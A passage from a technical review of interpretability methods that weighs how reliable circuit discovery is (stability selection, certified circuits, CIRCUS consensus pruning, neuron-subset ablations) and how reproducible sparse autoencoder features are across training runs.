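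The experiments suggest that changing the words within a template mostly changes which interchangeable edges a search selects, while changing the template often changes something that matters for behaviour. The copying result comes from simple tasks and one family of models, so it would be risky to assume that all variation between resamples is harmless.

### Stability selection

If a researcher is going to run the search many times anyway, an obvious rule is to keep the edges that keep coming back. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, worked out how many mistakes such a rule makes. Their method draws a random half of the data without replacement, runs any selection procedure on it, and repeats this about 100 times. It keeps the variables whose inclusion frequency is at least π, a threshold above one half. If p is the number of candidates and q the average number selected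 per run, the expected number of false selections is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p)

For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the bound gives:

| Edges selected per run (q) | π = 0.6 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 161 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 325 (1% of edges) | 16 | 4.1 |
| 650 (2% of edges) | 65 | 16 |

The square in the formula makes small circuits much safer. Doubling the number of edges per run quadruples the bound.

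The bound follows from splitting the data into two halves that share no prompts. Because the halves are independent, an irrelevant edge that a run selects with probability q/p is selected in both with probability (q/p)². If the split is repeated many times, an edge with an overall selection frequency of at least π must appear in both halves in at least a share 2π − 1 of the splits. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this for an irrelevant edge is at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1), and summing over p edges gives the bound. Varying only the pruning threshold on the same data offers no such guarantee, because it provides no independent halves.

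Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried the method on 4,088 gene measurements from 115 bacterial samples. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across samples, so they knew which variables were noise. Ordinary selection tuned for prediction included 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to enter were all unshuffled. A similar control for circuits would include edges the researcher knows have no effect.

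Besides independent data, the bound assumes that the original procedure does no worse than random guessing, which is easy to accept. It also assumes that the irrelevant variables are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them would not change the probabilities of selection. Edges in a transformer are almost certainly not exchangeable. An irrelevant edge into an influential component probably has noisier scores than an irrelevant edge elsewhere, and so passes the cutoff by luck more often. It is also unclear what would count as a false selection, because few edges in a trained network have an effect of exactly zero.

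*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) removes both assumptions by drawing the halves in complementary pairs and bounding a different quantity: the number of selected variables that have a low selection probability, whether or not they are irrelevant. If "low" means at most θ, the rule keeps on average at most θ/(2π − 1) times as many of these variables as a single run on half the data would select. In the paper's example, a procedure selects 50 of 1,000 variables, so the average selection probability is 0.05. With θ set to this average and π = 0.6, the rule keeps on average at most a quarter as many below-average variables as a single run would. For a circuit search that selects 1% of edges, with π = 0.9, the corresponding bound is 1.25%.

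This guarantee suits circuits better, and it shows that stability selection can filter out edges that were selected by luck. It doesn't remove an edge whose importance EAP overstates on every sample, because that edge's selection probability is near 1. It can also discard edges that matter, such as two redundant ones when each run keeps only one of them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann point out that one can instead record how often at least one member of a group is selected, which would be every time for the redundant pair.

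### What a certified circuit guarantees

Certified Circuits, the voting method of Anani and colleagues, protects against deliberate changes to the dataset as well as bad luck. If each run deletes any given prompt with probability d, and τ is the inclusion probability that an edge must exceed, the certificate covers up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log d⌋

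and the brackets mean rounding down. To see where this comes from, suppose that someone edits r prompts. A run deletes all of them with probability dʳ, and in that case the edit makes no difference. The inclusion probability can therefore fall by at most 1 − dʳ. An edge that started above τ stays above one half as long as dʳ is at least 1.5 − τ, and solving for r gives the formula.

Anani and colleagues used τ = 0.9 and d = 0.95 for IOI, which gives r = 9. For Greater-Than, they used the same τ with d = 0.99, which gives r = 50. That dataset has only 100 prompts, so half of them could change without overturning a certified decision. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty, because the method estimates the probabilities from 1,000 random runs.

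The drawback of the large radius is that the method mostly certifies edges on which single-prompt searches give the same result, because when d is 0.99, a run on 100 prompts keeps one prompt on average. About 37% of the runs would keep no prompts (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37). If an empty run counted as selecting nothing, no edge's selection probability could exceed 0.63, and none would qualify. Redrawing empty runs, or always keeping at least one prompt, would change the probabilities used to derive the formula.

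The proof also shows slightly less than the paper's claim that the certified circuit remains unchanged. It shows that most runs would still include each edge of that circuit after the edits. An edge's frequency could still drop from 0.9 to 0.51, and a fresh analysis of the edited prompts would then abstain on it. The proof doesn't cover edges on which the method initially abstained, so some of them could enter the circuit.

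The certificate covers only edits to the dataset, so the method can certify an edge that appears only because of a poor choice of ablation. For Greater-Than, the guarantee allows for replacing 50 prompts with a new template, but it covers only which edges the vote selects, not whether those edges work on the new template.

Anani and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy. Their results for image models are hard to interpret because they tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that always named the class would score 100%. On photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full model scored 7%, although a faithful circuit would have made the same mistakes as the model.

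The GPT-2 tests are better in this respect because the right answer changes from prompt to prompt. Certified circuits matched EAP-IG's perfect accuracy with 58% fewer edges on IOI and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. But Anani and colleagues chose τ and d for each task by accuracy and broke ties in favour of smaller circuits, so some of the reduction in edges may come from this tuning. On prompts with added distractions, certified circuits for a harder version of IOI scored 91%, compared with 85% for uncertified circuits and 79% for GPT-2 itself.

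## Attribution graphs and the neuron groups taken from them

Averaging over prompts can hide differences in how a model handles them. An attribution graph avoids this by describing how a model reached its output on a single prompt. Emmanuel Ameisen and other researchers at Anthropic introduced these graphs in 2025. The interpretability company Goodfire then tried the method on an already understood mechanism in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*.

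The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the likely next tokens, and the internal units that were active in between. These units usually belong to a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the model's MLPs with few units active at once. A graph that uses a transcoder also has nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Researchers can instead use the model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found these to be about as sparse as learned features.

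An edge's weight is the amount that one unit directly added to another unit's input on this prompt:

weight = (activation of the source) × (strength of the connection)

To make these amounts add up exactly, the researcher holds the attention patterns fixed at the values they took on the prompt. The graph therefore can't show why the attention heads attended where they did.

### Pruning by influence

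Even a short prompt such as "The capital of France is" can give a graph with tens of thousands of edges, so researchers prune it. They first take the absolute values of the edge weights and rescale them so that the weights into each node sum to 1. An edge's influence on the output is its rescaled weight multiplied by the influence of the node it points to.

In an invented example, the output gets 70% of its input from feature F and 30% from feature G. F gets 80% of its input from a token T and 20% from another feature, H. G gets half from each. Ignoring whatever feeds H, the edges rank as follows:

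| Edge | Influence | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| F → output | 0.70 | 35% |
| T → F | 0.56 | 63% |
| G → output | 0.30 | 78% |
| T → G | 0.15 | 86% |
| H → G | 0.15 | 93% |
| H → F | 0.14 | 100% |

The researcher keeps edges in order, starting from the top, until their combined share reaches a threshold. A threshold of 75% keeps three edges here, and 90% keeps five. A separate threshold for nodes works the same way.

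### One graph, many thresholds

Parekh's method, CIRCUS, measures how much the result depends on these thresholds by pruning one graph under B settings, each with its own node and edge thresholds. The inclusion frequency of an edge e is

s(e) = (number of settings under which e survives) / B

The edges with a frequency of 1 form the core, or consensus circuit. Contingent edges survive only some settings but have high influence, and noise edges have low frequency and low influence.

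Parekh's figures differ between versions of the work. Most of those below come from the preprint, where the consensus circuits for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B are about 40 times smaller than the union of all the pruned graphs. (Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists public transcoders for both models.) The abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning reports a 28-fold reduction, with the consensus circuit retaining 86% of the full graph's influence.

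The preprint describes one run with three settings in detail. In that run, 25,478 edges survived at least one setting, and 625 of these, the core, survived all three. Counted edge by edge, the core had 47% of the surviving edges' influence, and 6,214 contingent edges had 45%. No edges counted as noise. The other 18,639 edges had under 8% of the influence and seem not to fit the definition of core, contingent or noise.

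Reporting only the core would therefore leave out edges with nearly as much influence as the core. The preprint suggests reporting the contingent edges too, as alternative pathways. They may be, but an edge can also be contingent just because it is weaker than the core edges on the same path. To show that an edge belongs to an alternative pathway, a researcher would have to block the core and see whether the model still gives the answer.

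### When the settings are nested

Inclusion frequencies add little if the settings are nested, meaning that every edge that survives a strict setting also survives all the looser ones. In the example above, the 75% graph lies inside the 90% graph, so the consensus of the two is the 75% graph, and an edge's frequency only reflects how highly it ranked.

To avoid this, the settings have to differ in what they restrict. One could keep few nodes but nearly all the edges between them, while another keeps many nodes but only the strongest edges. Each would then discard some edges that the other keeps, so requiring an edge to appear under both settings would be a stricter test than requiring it to appear under either one alone.

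The settings in the three-setting run were almost certainly nested. Leaving out one of them enlarges the consensus from 625 edges to 6,917, while leaving out either of the others changes nothing. If the three graphs had 625, 6,917 and 25,478 edges, each inside the next, their pairwise Jaccard indices would be 0.025, 0.090 and 0.271, with a mean of 0.13. The preprint gives a range of 0.025 to 0.27 and a mean of 0.13. (It calls the decisive setting the loosest, but these counts fit only if it was the strictest.)

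So the consensus in this run was probably just the output of the strictest setting, and the 40-fold reduction compares the strictest graph with the loosest. Low overlap between nested graphs means only that they differ in size, but the preprint treats it as a reason to find their agreement informative.

Using more settings doesn't necessarily help. In another analysis, CIRCUS combined five node thresholds with five edge thresholds. "Influence retained" is the share of the total flow to the output that remains when only the selected edges are kept.

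| Minimum inclusion frequency | Edges | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8,178 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1,588 | 82% |
| 1.0 | 180 | 72% |

A full grid like this always contains one setting that is strictest on both thresholds, so the edges that survive all 25 settings are again roughly the edges of the graph from that setting. Resampling the settings gave a 95% interval of 180 to 265 edges for the core. The lower end is the original estimate, because a resample can leave out the strictest setting but can't contain a stricter one.

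### Closer to extreme bounds than to averaging

Requiring an edge to survive every setting resembles extreme bounds analysis, in which a variable could be rejected because of a single regression. Adding a setting can remove edges from the consensus core but never add any. The core shrank from 625 edges with three settings to 180 with 25, although the model hadn't changed.

The frequencies themselves are averages, but the settings get their weights in advance. If setting b has weight q_b, and the weights add up to 1, the general formula is

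s(e) = Σ q_b, summed over the settings under which e survives

CIRCUS gives every setting a weight of 1/B. The settings and their weights act as a prior over thresholds. CIRCUS never updates this prior because it doesn't score how well each pruned graph predicts the model's behavior. A Bayesian average would multiply each weight by such a score. Without that score, s(e) measures how often an edge survives pruning under the analyst's prior and provides no evidence about which threshold is right.

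Another option is to combine the scores before applying any cutoff. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) combines the scores that different circuit-finding methods give each edge by taking their average, minimum or maximum. If all the methods share a cutoff, the minimum keeps only the edges that every method would keep, and the maximum keeps any edge that at least one would keep. The average is less extreme than either if the methods' scores are on comparable scales.

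Demanding near-unanimity makes more sense when the votes come from different data, as in stability selection. Anani and colleagues compared certified circuits for image models with a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 subsamples. The majority vote was more accurate than a single search, and the certified circuits, which leave out neurons with split votes, were smaller and more accurate still. A split vote there means that a neuron's selection depended on which examples were in the subsample, whereas in CIRCUS it mostly means that an edge ranked in the middle.

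Parekh's blog post *The Parliament in the Model* describes a version of CIRCUS that varies the attribution method, the examples and the threshold, and requires more than 50% agreement for consensus. The experiments in the preprint vary only the pruning of one graph and require unanimity. Their core edges have therefore survived changes of threshold, but have not been tested against changes of method or data.

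### Does the consensus matter to the model?

Influence is a property of the graph, so Parekh also tested the consensus circuit by patching the models' activations. The experiment corrupts activations at many combinations of layer and token position, then restores some of them from a clean run. If the combinations that the circuit passes through are important, restoring them should recover the right answer better than restoring others.

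Restoring the consensus nodes recovered 19.4 logits on average over 20 prompts, compared with 6.8 for random nodes. The experiment could recover at most 22.2 logits, so these are 87% and 31% of the maximum.

The advantage depends on how the researcher corrupts the activations. Those figures come from setting activations to zero. When the corrupted values came from another prompt instead, the average recovery was 7.3 logits for the consensus nodes and 3.5 for random nodes, but the consensus nodes did better on only 12 of the 20 prompts, which could easily happen by chance. Ablating the consensus nodes also lowered the correct answer's logit only slightly more than ablating random ones, by an average of 22.2 versus 20.1.

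These tests support the claim that the consensus passes through useful places in the network. They provide little evidence about individual edges, because they restore or remove everything at a given layer and position.

The preprint tests edges on the graph itself by deleting one at a time and recomputing the total influence. The rank correlation between an edge's inclusion frequency and the resulting drop was only 0.29. Parekh attributes the low correlation to there being only three possible frequencies. Ties do limit the correlation, but probably not that much. The preprint gives average drops for 284 edges that survived two settings and 116 that survived all three. If each of the 116 had caused a larger drop than each of the 284, the correlation over these 400 edges would have been about 0.79. The average drop was much larger for core edges, so frequency reflects average differences between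 the groups but poorly predicts which individual edges matter.

Parekh also reports that the consensus can retain slightly less influence on average than a single graph pruned at a mid-range threshold. Part of the gap may come from size, since the consensus cannot have more edges than the graphs it comes from. The consensus is therefore useful mainly as protection against a bad threshold.

The conference abstract proposes using the share of influence retained to flag low-confidence outputs for human review. Parekh reports that 78% of the flagged outputs needed attention (precision) and that 90% of the outputs needing attention were flagged (recall). The method adds 16% to the computation. The natural comparison is with the probability the model assigns to its own answer, which requires no extra computation. In the preprint, that probability had a rank correlation of 0.69 with influence retained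 over 20 prompts, so the two signals may largely overlap.

### The Lion King group

Attribution graphs are also a source of hypotheses to test in the model itself. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had thought. He presented this as a working hypothesis and included a demonstration on Qwen3-32B.

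The model answers a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar", the film's villain. Goodfire picked out an 18-neuron "Lion King" group from an attribution graph. According to Yavuz, removing the group makes the model answer "Simba", the film's hero, and leaves "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers instead leaves "Scar" at 0.91.

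The experiment gives good evidence that something in the group matters for the answer, but it doesn't show that all 18 neurons do. The full group would pass the same test if only four of them affected the answer. The experiment also doesn't show whether another group would have had the same effect. Yavuz adds that the write-up leaves out how Goodfire chose the size of the group and what exactly "removing" a neuron involved.

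### Every subset of twelve neurons

Eighteen neurons have 262,144 subsets, which is a lot to test on a large model. Yavuz tested 12-neuron groups, which have only 4,096 subsets each, on two-step questions in three small models. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer Scar.

The quantity of interest is the margin,

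m = logit(final answer) − logit(intermediate answer)

Patching replaces the neurons' activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). If this lowers the margin by more than its original value, m₀, the model prefers "Simba" to "Scar" and the answer flips. Each group consisted of the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six ranked by a gradient estimate. Including the second six allowed neurons with weak individual effects to appear.

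| Model | Questions the full group flipped | Smallest flipping subset (median and range) | Smallest for the Lion King question | Flipped questions with two disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 (1–6) | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 2 (1–8) | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 2 (1–7) | 7 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. A single well-chosen neuron was enough to flip 8 of the 28 answers that the full group flipped, so most of a 12-neuron group is usually unnecessary for the effect in these models.

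However, the smallest subset is the best of many attempts. There are 495 ways to choose four neurons from twelve, and a typical choice has less effect than the best one. Measurement error could also push a few subsets over the threshold, since repeated measurements differed by up to 0.5 logits in some models.

The effects of individual neurons mostly add up, and their sum, scaled down somewhat, explained 84% to 90% of the variance between subsets in the typical question. The groups also carried over to other wordings of the same question but had little effect on different questions. This supports the claim that the neurons are tied to a particular question, even where no single neuron is essential.

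### Disjoint subsets and confidence

Disjoint flipping subsets were much more common where the model was less confident (a margin below 4), though Yavuz treats this link as exploratory.

Arithmetic alone would produce some link of this kind. Suppose that each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5 logits and that the effects add up. If m₀ is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, so it is easy to find two groups of five with no neuron in common. If m₀ is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must share at least six. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, so the group looks replaceable on the first question and irreplaceable on the second only because the model started with a larger margin on the second.

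Disjoint subsets are also only weak evidence that the model has two independent ways to reach "Scar". If tampering with either of two groups breaks the answer, the answer seems to depend on both. With true backups, like those for name copying in GPT-2, the answer would survive the loss of either group. Patching complicates this slightly because it pushes the model towards "Simba" as well as away from "Scar".

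There is better evidence of backups for simple facts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that models recall facts through several paths. Yavuz flipped an answer by changing only one or two neurons, but the questions required two steps. Small models often fail such questions anyway by giving the intermediate answer, and the patch supplied activations that favour that mistake.

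### A group that matters but carries no answer

In a separate experiment, Yavuz had Qwen3-0.6B choose between two options for a country's capital and selected 12 neurons by the effect of setting each to zero. Zeroing all 12 together lowered the margin between the two options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The individual effects added up almost exactly to the group's effect, and zeroing the same group lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

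When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values on other capital questions, the margin barely moved, even though by the usual standards this looks like a group that helps to recall capitals. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically varying by about 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.5. One neuron in layer 14 had the strongest effect on all ten of the original questions, even with the order of the options swapped.

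The model needs the signal from these neurons, but there is no sign that the signal carries information about Paris or Stockholm. It may act more like a constant that later layers depend on. Zero ablation does damage because it removes the constant, while resampling puts nearly the same constant back. The edge that carried only position information in Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer behaved the same way.

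Comparing the selected group with random neurons can't reveal this problem, because it shows only that the group matters more than an arbitrary one. The control has to use activations from a related question with a different answer. In the two-step experiment, where the model did respond to such replacements, activations from a different full question still lowered the margin by roughly half as much as the intended patch, so Yavuz doesn't claim that the groups encode only the intermediate answer. For the Lion King group, the equivalent check would be to insert the 18 neurons' activations from a riddle about another film.

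### Listing the minimal subsets

A minimal subset is one that changes the answer although none of its smaller parts does. Consider a group of four neurons, A to D, whose removal changes a model's answer. The usual demonstration looks the same in all of these cases:

| Minimal subsets | What the list reveals |
|---|---|
| {A} | A is enough, and B, C and D may be passengers |
| {A, B}, {A, C} | A is always needed, and B and C can replace each other |
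| {A, B}, {C, D} | No neuron is always needed |
| {A, B, C, D} | All four are needed |

A neuron that appears in every minimal subset has an inclusion frequency of 1 however one weights the subsets, so a claim about it doesn't depend on a prior. Yavuz generated answers with four of the four-neuron subsets for the Lion King question in Qwen3-1.7B. All four produced "Simba" and contained the same two neurons. A report could single out those two and describe the other neurons as variable. The disjoint subsets in the earlier table have weaker support, because Yavuz identified them from the margin alone and didn't check what the model would write.

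The frequencies depend on the original margin, so they still need to be reported with it. In the example with 12 equal neurons, there are 792 minimal subsets when m₀ is 2 and 220 when it is 4. Each neuron appears in 42% of them in the first case and 75% in the second, although its effect is the same in both. Yavuz recommends reporting the margin for this reason, along with the sizes of the sufficient subsets and a control with related content.

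Even long lists of minimal subsets are manageable. Because no minimal subset can contain another, a group of 12 neurons can have at most 924 of them, and a group of 18 at most 48,620. Searching upwards from single neurons can also save many runs, because once a subset flips the answer, no larger subset that contains it can be minimal. For a large model, a researcher could test a random sample of subsets of each size to learn roughly how many neurons the effect requires.

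The list would cover only the neurons in the group, so it would leave out any that matter mainly in combination or that the attribution graph missed. Its length in a small model also does not reliably predict its length in a large one. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons and the smallest needed 37.9%, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons. Qwen3-32B may therefore need far more of its 18 neurons than the two to four that were typically enough in Yavuz's models.

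## Learned features that change with the training run

In interpretability, the candidate explanations are often features that a second network has learned from the model's activations, and training that network again produces a different list of features. Economists who reran the growth regressions on revised data could follow each variable from one version to the next, because they used the same 67 variables every time.

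Researchers turned to learned features because many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate such mixtures. It converts a vector of activations x into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list:

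f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and σ sets most of them to zero. Each feature also has a direction, a column of W_dec, which the autoencoder adds to the reconstruction in proportion to the feature's activation. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂ while keeping few features active, either by penalizing the sum of the activations (L1) or by keeping only the k largest (TopK). The transcoders used to build attribution graphs work in much the same way.

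### Matching two dictionaries

Features are numbered arbitrarily, so researchers compare their directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize the average similarity. They did this once with the encoder's vectors and once with the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

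A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance. Among 32,768 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction would typically reach only about 0.15. But 0.7 is still a loose standard, because two directions with that similarity are 46° apart.

Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries trained on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features, and two of 32,768 features for an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42%. Among nine Pythia dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

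That last figure is much higher than it would be if every feature had the same independent 42% chance of appearing in each new run. In that case, only about 1% of features would be missing from all eight (0.58⁸ = 0.013). So some features must recur in nearly every run and others in almost none.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often features recur across training runs, using 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each for GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. This share, called the inclusion frequency, averaged about 0.75, but 52% of features appeared in at least 95% of the runs and 10% appeared in at most 5%.

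The 0.75 is not comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues matched only the decoder's directions. The choice of rule can greatly change the share of features that match. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied both kinds of rule to the same dictionaries, which they had trained on images of handwritten digits. They found matches for 48% of features using decoder similarity alone, but for 1.7% using Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule.

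### Why features fail to recur

One reason features change between training runs is too little training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B trained on smaller amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of features had a strict match in the larger run, and with 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction was already good at 5 million tokens, so a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that another run would find the same features.

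More data doesn't remove the problem, though. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of features that almost never recur levelled off at about 8%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge as both amounts grow, but the proof assumes the best dictionary is unique apart from the order of its features.

Gerasimov and colleagues show how that assumption can fail. They built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each run produced its own set. The unstable features of GPT-2 behave similarly, since those from one run span nearly the same region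 of the activation space as those from another. The individual features are therefore non-identifiable, but this does not undermine a claim about the region they span.

A feature that fails to recur may still have a clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose found one that responds to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and has no counterpart in the other dictionary. But a clear meaning is weak evidence that the feature belongs to the model, because Gerasimov and colleagues also got plausible automatic explanations from dictionaries trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. Recurrence did distinguish the trained model from the random one, since most of the stable features disappeared when the weights were random.

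### Important features that almost never recur

On average, the features that matter most to the model are also the most reproducible, as one would expect. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features damaged the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

The pattern can reverse at the very top of the ranking, where features can be less likely than random ones to have a match in another run. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In five of their ten models, including GPT-2, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run. Among 50 features picked at random, only 19 to 27 would have had no match.

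Delisle and Tan trace this to a few extremely large activations, which put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, v. One feature pointing along v can reconstruct it. So can two features that each point partly elsewhere:

p = 0.5v + 0.87u

q = 0.5v − 0.87u

where u is at right angles to v. Since p + q = v, the pair does the job perfectly. Another run might use a different direction w in place of u, and its version of p would have a similarity of only 0.25 to the first. Removing p does great damage, because q then adds a large unwanted amount of −u that p had been cancelling. The damage shows how much the reconstruction depends on p, but the model itself has no particular use for that direction.

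TopK doesn't favor either solution as long as the number of active features stays within its limit. An L1 penalty favors the solution without the pair, because the pair requires twice the total activation. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the average share of the top 50 features found in another run rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Anyone who picks features for a circuit by their ablation effect should first check that those features recur across runs.

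### What happens as the dictionary grows

A researcher also has to choose the number of features. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, larger dictionaries overlapped less between seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares dictionaries of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2.

Some features in a larger dictionary are new. For example, one in the 1,536-feature dictionary responds to "make sure" and has no close match in the 768-feature dictionary. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Other features in a larger dictionary are more specific versions of features in the smaller one. In an earlier study, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary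 text.

Features can also merge. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features and use two at a time, such as "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and use only one at a time. Training rewards the second arrangement for being sparser, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

Leask and colleagues looked for merged features by training a second autoencoder on the directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. A language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives the correct list of features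 and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task.

### Ways to increase agreement

Several changes to training make dictionaries more consistent. Jedryszek and Crook penalised large weights. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with a separate optimisation that finds the best activations for each input. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, dropped near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most.

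| Change | Effect on agreement | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty instead of TopK (Gerasimov and colleagues) | Features in at least 95% of runs rise from 52% to 81% | Explained variance falls from 0.89 to 0.83 |
| Penalty on weights (Jedryszek and Crook) | Strictly shared features rise from under 2% to about 35% of those still active | About 90% of features die |
| Optimisation for each input (Choi and colleagues) | Consistency of directions is 17.6% above the average of six autoencoder types, and consistency of activations 35.9% | Much more computation per input |
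| Removing the dominant direction (Delisle and Tan) | Shared features among the top 50 rise from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% | Agreement across the whole dictionary stays at 44–68% |
| Pooling several runs (Gerasimov and colleagues) | Nearly all the selected features are ones that recur often | Requires several training runs |

The gain from penalising weights is smaller than it looks, because the dictionary shrank from 16,384 working features to about 1,700. So 35% of it is roughly 600 features, compared with up to 330 before. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary would have much the same effect.

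Pooling looks better, because after brief further training the new dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. But its consistency partly results from how Gerasimov and colleagues selected the features. The further training also moved some features towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead combines the outputs of eight autoencoders. Averaging independently trained autoencoders gave more stable features than a single larger one, but worse reconstruction on two of the models. Training them in sequence, so that each corrects the errors left by the ones before it, improved both stability and reconstruction over the larger autoencoder. The same feature can appear up to eight times in the combined dictionary, so counting its entries can overstate the number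 of distinct features.

Agreement between runs is worth pursuing only if it brings the dictionary closer to what the model represents. Choi and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known features, and found that methods whose runs agreed more also recovered the true directions better (a correlation of 0.90). This is encouraging, but those data have a true dictionary with random directions. If a model's features lie in shared planes, or have no natural level of detail, a method could produce the same arbitrary dictionary in every run.

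### Counting a concept that splits

An inclusion frequency has no meaning for a learned feature until someone decides which features in other dictionaries count as the same one. Suppose a researcher trains ten dictionaries. Five contain a single feature for base64 text, and five contain one feature for base64 letters and another for base64 digits, at right angles to each other. The directions are related by

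whole = 0.8 × letters + 0.6 × digits

so "whole" has a similarity of 0.8 to "letters" and 0.6 to "digits". The share of the ten runs that contain a match for each feature depends on the rule:

| Matching rule | Whole | Letters | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| At least 0.5, one partner each | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| At least 0.5, partners may be reused | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

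All ten dictionaries represent base64 text, and five of them separate letters from digits. These facts should be reported separately, because the strictest rule makes base64 look like a concept that half the runs miss, while the loosest makes the digits feature seem to be in every dictionary.

Pooling the features without matching them causes a different error. The ten runs produce 15 features, and ten of those come from the runs that split the concept. Weighting every feature equally would give those runs two thirds of the total weight. Dilution priors correct this kind of imbalance in growth regressions.

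Dropping near-duplicates from the pool doesn't fully solve this, because two features can both be similar to a third without being similar to each other. If A and C each have a similarity of 0.7 to B, A and C can still be at right angles. A procedure that starts with B would treat all three as one feature, while one that starts with A would keep both A and C. The threshold is also a matter of judgement. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for dictionaries of a Gemma model.

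One solution is to match groups of features, counting a concept as present if a few features together can rebuild its direction. The group has to be small, because a dictionary with more features than dimensions can usually rebuild any direction if it uses enough of them. Running the same search on random directions would show how easily it succeeds by chance. A researcher could then report how often the group and its members appear under several thresholds, as with the overlapping measures of schooling.

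Even then, the frequencies would cover only part of the uncertainty. Paulo and Belrose kept the data and its order fixed, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so both sets of figures measure sensitivity to the starting weights. Changing the dataset or dictionary size would add to the variation.

### Using the model's own neurons

The matching problem doesn't arise for neurons within a given model, because training fixes them and every researcher sees the same ones. Another lab can test the 18 neurons in the Lion King group without obtaining anyone's dictionary. Researchers could agree to use one published dictionary, but it would lack whatever features its seed left out.

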